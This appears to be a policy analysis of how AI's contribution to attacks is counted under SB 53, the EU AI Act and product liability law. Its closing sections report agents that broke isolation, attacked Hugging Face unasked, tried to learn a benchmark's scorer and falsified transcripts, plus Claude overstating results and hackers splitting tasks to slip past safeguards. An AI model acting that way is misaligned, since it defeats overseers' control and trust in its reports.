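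Excess-death estimates can be very uncertain. A Harvard-led survey of Puerto Rican households estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 793 to 8,498. The method also cannot detect small numbers of deaths, such as the one death in London, which would not be noticeable in a chart of the city's weekly mortality. An investigator should therefore use both methods where possible, examining individual records for deaths clearly linked to the outage and using the statistical total to check how many the records have missed.

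### Contributing to the deaths or only to the incident

Suppose A helped the attacker shut down the patient monitors, and he disabled the ambulance dispatch system without any AI. Forty-five patients die because of the monitor shutdown and 15 because of the dispatch outage. All 60 deaths count if A only has to contribute to the incident, but if it has to contribute to each death, only 45 count and the threshold is not met.

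SB 53's wording supports the stricter reading. The developer's activity must materially contribute "to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and those deaths and injuries must also arise from a single incident. Legislators could have written that contributing to the incident was enough. The choice of reading doesn't matter in the original case, where A helped with the one shutdown that led to every death, but it would matter in a larger attack that used different tools against different systems.

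### How long after the attack deaths count

Some victims of cyberattacks die long after the computers are working again. Teiranni Kidd gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama during a ransomware attack in July 2019. Her daughter was born unresponsive, with the umbilical cord around her neck, and died of brain damage nine months later. Kidd's lawsuit blames the attack, which had limited the staff's view of fetal heartbeat monitors, according to Miliard's *Hospital ransomware attack led to infant's death, lawsuit alleges*.

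SB 53 sets no time limit. A child in this position would count from birth as a serious injury, so her later death would not change the total. Under a definition that counts only deaths, her death could push an incident past the threshold nine months after the event. US road-safety statistics count only deaths within 30 days of a crash, a rule that would exclude her. California's homicide law allows more time, presuming that a killing was not criminal only if the victim dies more than three years and a day after the injury.

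Counting deaths over a longer period does not always produce a higher total. McGlave and colleagues found no clear rise in mortality within 30 days of discharge, a measure that appears to include deaths in hospital. The measure may have been too imprecise to show a rise, or the attacks may have hastened some deaths by a few weeks, so that patients who would have died soon after going home died in the hospital instead. Those deaths would then appear in an estimate of excess deaths for the first week but not in one for two months. The law generally treats hastening a death as causing it, which is a reason to prefer a short period for excess-death estimates and a long one for deaths that doctors can trace individually.

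Nobody yet knows much about the slower effects of ransomware attacks. An attack may force a hospital with little money to cut services, which could harm patients years later. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a $2.4 million federal grant for the first study of long-term effects on rural and safety-net hospitals.

### What makes a single incident

One intrusion can affect many hospitals, and the largest attack in McGlave and colleagues' data hit 22. According to Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*, 70 percent of ransomware attacks on healthcare providers in 2021 affected several facilities at once, up from 18 percent in 2016. If A entered a shared network and shut down 22 hospitals overnight, the deaths would almost certainly arise from a single incident, even if no hospital had more than five deaths.

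Suppose instead that the attacker uses the same commands from A against three unconnected hospitals on three weekends, killing 20 people each time. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have counted these deaths together, because it covered a single "scheme or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. Legislators deleted those words, which suggests that the three attacks should now count separately. The state could reply that the act, in AGORA's copy, requires courts to construe it liberally, but a judge would need a strong reason to restore what the legislature removed.

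Insurers fought over similar wording after hijackers flew two planes into the World Trade Center in 2001. The leaseholder had about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence, and the two sides disputed whether the attack was one occurrence or two. Insurers whose policy form grouped losses from a series of similar causes had to pay for only one. A jury found two occurrences for another group of insurers, whose policies did not define the term. SB 53 does not define "single incident" either, so it is unclear whether attacks spread over a month, each with a toll below 50, would count as one.

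### Lost revenue and damage to property

An attack can also meet SB 53's threshold by causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The two thresholds are separate, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither. SB 53's definition of property includes intangible property, so encrypted patient records can probably count as damaged even if every computer still works. A ransom is also lost property. One negotiator told Tradeoffs (2023) that a clinic had paid $435,000 in bitcoin to recover its files.

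Revenue from cancelled operations is harder to classify because the hospital never had that money, but it probably does not count as "loss of property". Legislators removed the word "money" from the July draft, which supports this reading. A regulator could argue that legislators excluded falls in equity value only because "loss of property" would otherwise cover purely financial losses. But a share is property that somebody already owns, so legislators had reason to exclude a fall in its price even if future income never counted.

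McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs an average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66 percent of its annual total. Even if lost revenue counted as damage, an attack would have to hit about 667 such hospitals to reach $1 billion. That sum would also overstate the public's loss, since nearby hospitals treated most of the displaced patients and were paid for it.

### Whole and fractional counting

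Once investigators agree that the attack killed 60 patients and that A materially contributed, they must decide how many deaths to count against A. Whole counting assigns all 60, while fractional counting assigns a share that depends on the method used to measure A's contribution. The last column shows how many people an attack would have to kill before A's count exceeded 50.

| Method | Deaths counted against A | Deaths counted against B | Total for both | Toll needed to pass A's threshold |
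|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 60 | 60 | 120 | 51 |
| Attributable fraction against no AI | 36 | 36 | 72 | 84 |
| Shapley share | 20 | 20 | 40 | 151 |
| Addition to the other model | 10 | 10 | 20 | 301 |

A passes the threshold only under whole counting. Comparing each model separately with no AI attributes a total of 72 deaths to A and B, although the attack killed 60, because successes that either model could have enabled are counted toward both. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they add the cancer deaths attributable to smoking to those attributable to asbestos. The Shapley shares total 40 because the other 20 deaths are assigned to the baseline without AI.

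All 60 deaths depended on A if the attack would have failed without it; otherwise, none did. The fractional figures therefore don't estimate how many patients A killed. A count of 10 represents a one-in-six chance that all 60 deaths depended on A. Such fractions describe the average over many attacks, but a single-incident threshold has to be applied to one attack.

SB 53's wording supports counting every death, not just a share, once a causal link is accepted. The clause sets its threshold as a number of people, and "materially contribute" describes the link between the developer's activity and their deaths. A regulator who reduced 60 deaths to 20 because the developer's contribution was partial would be using that contribution twice, once to decide whether it was material and again to reduce the total. On the same reading, a material contribution to $1.2 billion of damage passes the threshold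 even if the model's share would be $400 million.

The main objection to whole counting is that it can treat a model that contributed moderately to the harm as harshly as one that caused nearly all of it. This matters little under SB 53, which a California State Senate press release described as imposing no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. A legislature that wanted to base damages on the deaths and losses could use whole counting to decide whether the law applies, then divide the damages according to each party's share of the harm.

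### Effects on developers and on public statistics

Whole counting gives A's developer a strong reason to keep A's contribution below the level that counts as material, but little reason to reduce a large contribution to a moderate one, since the count stays at 60. Fractional counting rewards every reduction, but it lets developers avoid the threshold in attacks where several models helped. With Shapley shares, neither model would pass the threshold even if an attack killed 150 people. For incident reporting, a rule that sometimes produces two reports of the same attack is better than one that produces none.

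Those two accounts could distort public statistics. SB 53 does not require California's reporting form to include a death toll or an incident number. If officials added the tolls that A's and B's developers described, the state's annual summary could show 120 deaths, and readers of the anonymised figures could not detect the duplication. Officials should count each incident's deaths once and separately record how many models contributed.

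Fractional figures are more useful for estimating how many deaths AI adds over many attacks. Suppose 100 men like the hospital's attacker all have A and B, and 30 of them succeed, killing 60 people each, or 1,800 in total. Without AI, 10 would have succeeded and killed 600, so the two models together add 1,200 deaths. Whole counting would attribute all 1,800 deaths to A, but removing A while leaving B available would prevent only five successful attacks and save 300 people.

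## The EU standard: incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm

Under the European Union's AI Act, one death can be enough to require a report, so nobody has to decide whether a toll of 60 should count against a model as 60 or 20. The Act still requires a causal link, because it covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm. That wording sounds broader than "materially contribute" in California's SB 53, but the European Commission has proposed interpreting it with a but-for test, which would make it narrower than SB 53's wording in some cases.

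### The listed harms

Article 3(49) of the Act treats an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

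DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of how vague these terms are. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would set a low standard for some of them. Harm to health can be serious if it prolongs a hospital stay. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. An incident in which an AI system wrecked one car could therefore qualify, whereas SB 53's threshold for property damage is more than $1 billion.

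The infrastructure clause is harder to satisfy because the disruption must be irreversible. If a hospital restored its network within a week, the shutdown would probably not qualify, but a permanent loss of patient records could.

### When a provider has to report

Article 73 requires reports from providers of high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment software, credit scoring and safety components of some products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

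After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. A company that thinks there is a 30 percent chance its system led to the death cannot wait for proof, though it can send an incomplete report and finish it later. SB 53 does not specify how sure a developer must be about the cause.

The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. This rule, which has no equivalent in SB 53, should make the causal test easier to apply later.

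### A but-for test over a long chain

Under the Commission's draft, an incident is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". This only has to be probable.

The test compares what happened with what would have happened without the incident, not without the AI system. Suppose a system wrongly reports that a scan is clear and a doctor misses the tumour. If she would have found it with a correct analysis, the error caused the harm, even if she would also have missed it without AI. Uplift trials usually compare outcomes with and without AI, and that comparison would not attribute the harm to the system.

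"Indirectly" allows more steps between the error and the harm. In the European Commission's examples, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis after relying on a faulty image analysis, and a bank refuses a loan because a system has wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. The Commission attributes the harm to the AI system even though the doctor or the bank makes the final decision.

The chain can be long, but the harm must still depend on the error. The error would fail the test if the doctor had never looked at the analysis and had made the same mistake for her own reasons. It would also fail if she had relied on the analysis but would have made the same mistake had the analysis been correct. Under the weak reading of SB 53, the error could count in the second case because it played a more than trivial part in what she did.

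The words "in its concrete form" loosen the but-for test. German criminal courts use almost the same phrase to stop a defendant from arguing that something else would have killed the victim later. Under this approach, a death on Monday is a different harm from the same person's death on Friday. Wright and Puppe's objection to overly detailed descriptions of a harm still applies. The phrase also does not solve the two-fires problem if both fires would have burned the house at the same moment and in the same way.

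The Commission limits causation to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. Foreseeable misuse is also wrong use, so the exclusion makes sense only if it depends mainly on whether the use or error was unexpected. A provider should expect that a tired doctor may trust a confident but wrong analysis, but probably need not expect a burglar to use recruitment software to find out when people are at work.

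### Exceptions, delays and unfinished guidance

The Commission's medical examples illustrate its causal test well, but the incidents they describe might not have to be reported under Article 73. For AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, the article requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Software that analyses scans for diagnosis is usually a medical device, so its provider would report a death under the separate rules for devices. The Commission applies the same limit to AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, because other EU laws already require incident reports there. Article 73's rule on deaths would still apply to AI in machinery, lifts and toys.

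Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and the new date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028. In September, artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73. Both can be right because Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it depends on those rules to identify high-risk systems, so providers probably have nothing to report under it before December 2027.

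The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission announced a draft on September 26, nearly two months late (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The draft's but-for test is therefore a proposal, and even a final version would not bind the EU's courts.

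### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the one behind chatbot A, fall under a separate rule if they have systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

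The European Commission's draft does not cover these reports and notes that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not models. No official text therefore applies the but-for test to a general-purpose model. The EU's voluntary code of practice uses the phrase "directly or indirectly" and, for deaths, accepts a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause. According to act legal, the code's deadlines for deaths and infrastructure match those in Article 73, and a final report is due within 60 days after the provider resolves the incident.

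The code also requires the provider to describe the chain of events that led to the incident and the model's part in it. The provider must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any way users got around its safeguards. Officials can learn much more from this than from a statement of whether the model contributed. But the provider of an open-weight model may have no inputs or outputs to describe.

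Providers can also group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. In the EU this mainly saves paperwork, since each death already counts by itself, whereas in California grouping three attacks could determine whether they meet the casualty threshold.

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code also requires providers to consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, when they reassess risks. This lets a provider learn from a failed attack without first deciding what harm it caused.

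### What OpenAI reported

The duty to report remains unclear even without a casualty threshold. In July 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it about the Hugging Face break-in (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not filed a report on a separate incident, in which its agents had allegedly tried to exploit a flaw in the software registry RubyGems. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

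Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* and Hennis say it did, while Euractiv says it did not. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could have been the July one.

Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, and the agents' conduct was at least partly visible online. The dispute was over how severe an incident must be to require reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

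Another gap is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament warn that this leaves people unprotected. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the Commission was requesting information at that stage and had not found a breach.

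If the members of parliament are right, a developer might not have to report a death during a test, even if its model had plainly caused it. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering a model's "development" and "use" as well as its deployment.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Victims in the EU can claim compensation without relying on the AI Act. The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

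Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive sometimes requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

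Suppose a software error makes an infusion pump deliver too much of a drug, and a patient on the pump dies of an overdose. The manufacturer would have to show that the overdose had another cause, such as a nurse entering the wrong figure, and the patient's family would not have to trace the error through the pump's code to the fatal dose.

Even if the nurse also made a mistake, the manufacturer would owe the full damages, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act helped cause the harm. The victim's own fault can reduce that liability. Under California's Proposition 51, by contrast, a careless defendant owes non-economic damages only in proportion to its share of the fault.

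Families suing over a chatbot may find it harder to prove that the product was defective than that it caused the harm. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product because of a column that had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The result was similar to that in the American mushroom case, Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons. A claimant could reply that a chatbot is software and that its safeguards, not its ideas, were defective.

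The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In some cases, the directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The New Indian Express reports that the EU has shelved the directive, so victims in negligence claims must still prove causation under each country's ordinary law.

### The EU and US texts compared

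| Text | Causal phrase | If another person acts | Size of harm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Incident "directly or indirectly" leads to harm; a but-for test in the Commission's draft | The link survives if the use was intended or foreseeable | One death or another listed harm | Report within 2 to 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the code of practice | Same phrase, but no official test for models | Provider describes the chain of events | Same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Report to the AI Office |
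| Product Liability Directive | Defect caused the damage, with presumptions | Manufacturer's liability stays the same | No minimum | Compensation |
| SB 53's catastrophic risk | Developer's activity will "materially contribute" | Help with weapons counts; a cyberattack that a person directs does not | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Risk assessments and incident reports |
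| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Caused or materially enabled" | A cyberattack counts if the model gave precise instructions | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | Release ban; penalties for violations |

The EU and California thresholds differ less in size than the table suggests, because SB 53 also requires reports of single deaths that result from stolen weights or a loss of control. But the full difference remains when a person directs an attack through an ordinary subscription, so 60 deaths may not be reportable in California even though one may be in the EU.

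### Weaker evidence for a report than for a penalty

A provider that reports an incident needlessly wastes some of its own time and the regulator's. If it misses a real one, other people may die in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that the model caused the harm, *c* the cost of a needless report and *m* the cost of missing a real case. Reporting is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

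*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If missing a real case is 19 times as bad as filing a needless report, a provider should report whenever the probability that its model contributed exceeds 5 percent. Punishing an innocent company may be as bad as excusing a responsible one, in which case a penalty requires a probability of at least 50 percent. There is about a one-in-six chance that an attacker who also had model B needed chatbot A, which on these figures is high enough for a report but far too low for a penalty.

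Each needless report does more harm as the number of reports grows. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. An official who spends a morning on a trivial case may get to a serious one a day late.

A loose causal link can still lead to a penalty indirectly, if the provider fails to report the incident. Latham & Watkins describes fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for failing to report. The authority would have to prove that the provider had reason to suspect a link, not that the link existed, and emails between the provider's engineers might be enough proof.

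As Hennis notes, signatories to the code recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This gives providers one less reason not to report, but it does not clearly stop victims from using the report as evidence, and the Product Liability Directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant documents. A lawyer might therefore advise a provider to report promptly and write as little as possible about the cause.

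### The hospital attack under the EU rules

Suppose the hospital is in Germany and the developer of chatbot A has signed the code of practice. A is not intended for any of the high-risk uses, so Article 73 does not apply. If A's model has systemic risk, its developer has 10 days to report the deaths once it suspects that A helped cause them. The limit is two days if the attack permanently destroyed patient records and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. The incident counts even though the attacker controlled the attack, whereas SB 53 would probably exclude it for that reason.

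A's developer might argue that no "incident or malfunctioning" occurred, because A answered the questions it received. That argument is weak if the developer had trained A to refuse them. B's developer would have a stronger argument if it had trained B to help with attacks, because the Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Under that description, a model built without safeguards cannot have a serious incident, even though a model whose safeguards failed can. The ordinary meaning of "incident" avoids this result because it covers any event in which use of the model leads to harm.

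The Commission's but-for test, if it applied to models, could also give a different answer from a test based on the number of deaths. Suppose without A, the attacker would have broken in with B four days later and killed 60 people. Some of the original victims would have gone home by then, and other patients would have died instead. Although A made no difference to the number of deaths, it was a but-for cause of the deaths of those who would have gone home. Under Article 3(49), one such death is enough. The state would need evidence that A had saved the attacker time, which the group's success rates cannot provide.

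B's maker is not a provider under the EU's one-third criterion. If C has systemic risk, any duty to report an incident involving B would therefore fall on C's developer. But the rules do not clearly count what a fine-tuned copy does as an incident involving the original model.

The victims' families could sue A's developer under the Product Liability Directive if A reached the market after the new rules took effect. They would have to prove that A's safeguards were defective. A court might then presume that the defect led to the shutdown, and the developer could try to rebut this with evidence that the attacker would have succeeded with B. If the rebuttal failed, the attacker's guilt would not reduce the developer's liability. The families could seek the full $180 million in Germany, to the extent that German law compensates their non-economic losses, compared with the $78 million they could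 collect from A's developer in California for the same assumed losses.

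## How investigators judged AI's role in real attacks

Police, prosecutors and AI companies have described the part AI played in several real attacks. The deadliest killed eight people, far fewer than the 50 deaths in SB 53's threshold clause, but these descriptions still show what investigators try to establish, which is usually less than the causal tests require.

### Two explosions

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the truck exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries. At a news conference covered by MPR News (2025), Sheriff Kevin McMahill called generative AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first incident he knew of on US soil "where ChatGPT is utilized to help an individual build a particular device".

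Police showed slides of questions that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, guns and where to buy materials legally, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports more than 17 prompts within an hour, written in plain English without the usual tricks to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Police had not released the full prompts. In a statement quoted by Police1, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

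The sheriff and OpenAI could both be right. McMahill was describing how Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI was making the argument behind the exclusions for public information. Neither addressed whether Livelsberger could have built the device without ChatGPT. He had served in the special forces and may have known much of what he asked. Officials were unsure what had set off the explosion, so they could not connect it to any particular answer from ChatGPT.

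On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and was the only person who died. The blast gutted the clinic and broke nearby windows (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*). A phone found at the scene led investigators to Daniel Park, who had allegedly searched for information with an AI chatbot (Fox News, *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic*). A CNBC headline collected by the AI Incident Database attributes to the FBI the broader claim that the "suspects used AI chat program to help plan attack".

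Investigators described Park's contribution in much more detail than the chatbot's. In the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors accuse him of paying for and shipping large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. The AI Incident Database's *Daniel Park* does not name the chatbot, and without a name, nobody outside the investigation could attribute anything to a particular developer. Park died in custody on June 24, 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so his case never reached trial, where lawyers might have tested the evidence.

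### Knife attacks in Finland and Switzerland

In May 2025 a boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. A district court convicted the 16-year-old of three counts of attempted murder but did not punish him, because a psychiatric evaluation found him not criminally responsible. The police said he had made hundreds of searches with AI before the attack, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. In a manifesto attributed to him, he claimed to have used ChatGPT in his planning. The AI Incident Database's *AI search technology* lists queries on subjects from anatomy to police procedures.

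The number of searches is a poor measure of how much the AI contributed, because a single answer can solve the problem that was stopping an attacker and hundreds of others may mostly repeat what he already knows. It is better evidence of how long the boy prepared. The psychiatric finding that he did not understand the consequences of his actions could make it harder for a developer to argue that his free choice was a superseding cause.

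The same database covers an earlier attack, in Zürich in October 2024, in which a 23-year-old student seriously injured three five-year-old boys. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT where and when to find children, among other things. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. As in Finland, the questions are strong evidence that he planned the attack, whether or not the answers helped him.

### The Florida State University shooting

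A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee on April 17, 2025. Accounts differ on whether he injured five or six others. Phoenix Ikner, a student, faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder.

WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* describes chat logs in which ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the shooting, answered a question about handling his gun. He opened fire during the busy hours. He may have relied on ChatGPT for the timing, but he could also have guessed when students go to lunch. The answer about the gun could be a but-for cause if he could not have fired it otherwise, which depends on what he already knew and whether he had time to find out another way.

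Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in April 2026 that ChatGPT "may have likely been used to assist" the Florida State University gunman. Later that month he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI (Wood, 2026, *Florida AG Uthmeier launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT, OpenAI*). The state filed a civil case on June 1, and in September Uthmeier sought to halt the company's development work (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*). *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (OECD, 2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, omits the qualifiers "may" and "likely" from his first statement. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

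OpenAI says it identified the suspected account after the shooting and gave the information to police. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* also quotes Jack Campbell, the local prosecutor, who declined to discuss the ChatGPT evidence before trial. He said such records often help investigators learn what suspects were doing and thinking. That use of the logs differs from Uthmeier's, because a question about how many victims attract media attention is strong evidence of Ikner's intent even if ChatGPT refused to answer it.

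The two uses can also conflict. Florida is seeking the death penalty against Ikner, and the more strongly it argues that ChatGPT encouraged or equipped him, the more material his lawyers have to argue for sparing his life. In October 2026 they asked for everything the state had gathered in its ChatGPT investigation and lawsuit, including material that might help him on guilt or punishment. Lawyers argued over the evidence on December 1, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*, and his trial is due to begin on June 8, 2027.

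OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). This argument concerns legal responsibility, and it could succeed even if Ikner had needed ChatGPT's answers to carry out the shooting.

### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

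On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two died at the family's home and six at a school, where she then killed herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her descriptions of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The company banned her account, and she opened a second one. It did not report her because it had decided that she did not pose a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

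The early debate was therefore about OpenAI's failure to warn anyone. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* quotes Marc Miller, Canada's culture minister, calling the failure "fundamentally a human error". Human error would not necessarily excuse the company under a clause like SB 53's, which concerns the developer's activity and can cover people's mistakes in deploying a model.

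The focus changed in September, when the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The chats allegedly included tactical advice and suggestions for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards (CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026)). A second article, in November, alleged that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had made and later advised her on improving it (CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026)).

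These allegations involve three possible contributions to the deaths, and each needs different evidence. The advice about the device contributed only if she used the device in the attack or relied on the advice in some other way. To show that encouragement mattered, an investigator would need to know how firm her intentions were before the conversations. Whether the failure to warn contributed depends on what the police would have done with a warning. They had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns, so another warning might have changed nothing, although it might have been the first to mention guns and mass killing.

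Few people have been able to check the evidence. Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts* reports that Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman claims to have copies of the chats, which OpenAI did not release after the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said every company it had asked for information had complied, but did not confirm that it had the chats. The office of Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, said he had not known of the chats before the article. In April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was still negotiating with OpenAI over access to the company's safety protocols.

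### An espionage campaign and a share of the work

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored it. The hackers told Claude they were doing legitimate security tests and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. They broke into a few of their targets.

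Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. This estimate is more precise than saying hackers "used" Claude, but it doesn't measure how much the attacks depended on Claude.

The percentage of the work a model did doesn't measure how much the attack depended on it. Suppose a break-in takes 100 hours of work and a model does 90 of them. If the group has enough skilled staff to do those 90 hours itself, the attack might happen a week later without the model. In another break-in, people do 90 hours and the model spends 10 finding a flaw they could not have found, so the attack would have failed without it. The percentage also depends on the unit. A model that sends thousands of rapid commands may account for nearly all the commands but a smaller share of the time a human team would have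 needed.

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An estimate of Claude's labour includes these failures, even though they would have slowed the hackers down.

AI's share of the work is more relevant to SB 53's condition that a cyberattack have no meaningful human oversight. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in and decided which data to take. Those decisions look meaningful even if they took little time, so a 90 percent automated attack could still fall outside the clause.

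Anthropic held the logs, identified the group and calculated the percentage. Security researchers complained that it had not published the technical details others would need to check its account or look for the same intruders. Anthropic has reasons to prefer either a low or a high estimate, because a high one reveals embarrassing misuse but also advertises what Claude can do.

### The Hugging Face breach

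In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of design mistakes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

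METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before METR's investigation, described the goal as stealing the answers. METR corrected this account by reading the agents' written reasoning, evidence that investigators of a human attacker do not have.

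The agents also worked on ways to falsify those records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified commands, all on a small scale. In this respect, the records of an AI system that acts by itself are less reliable evidence than a chatbot's log of a user's questions, because the system may alter them.

OpenAI controlled what outsiders could examine. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced its judgments in drafting and editing.

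The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95 percent of the activity, and that they had used one of the models involved in the bad behaviour to analyse it. The investigators returned to OpenAI twice for more data, which improved the evidence but also shows that the first two days had not been enough.

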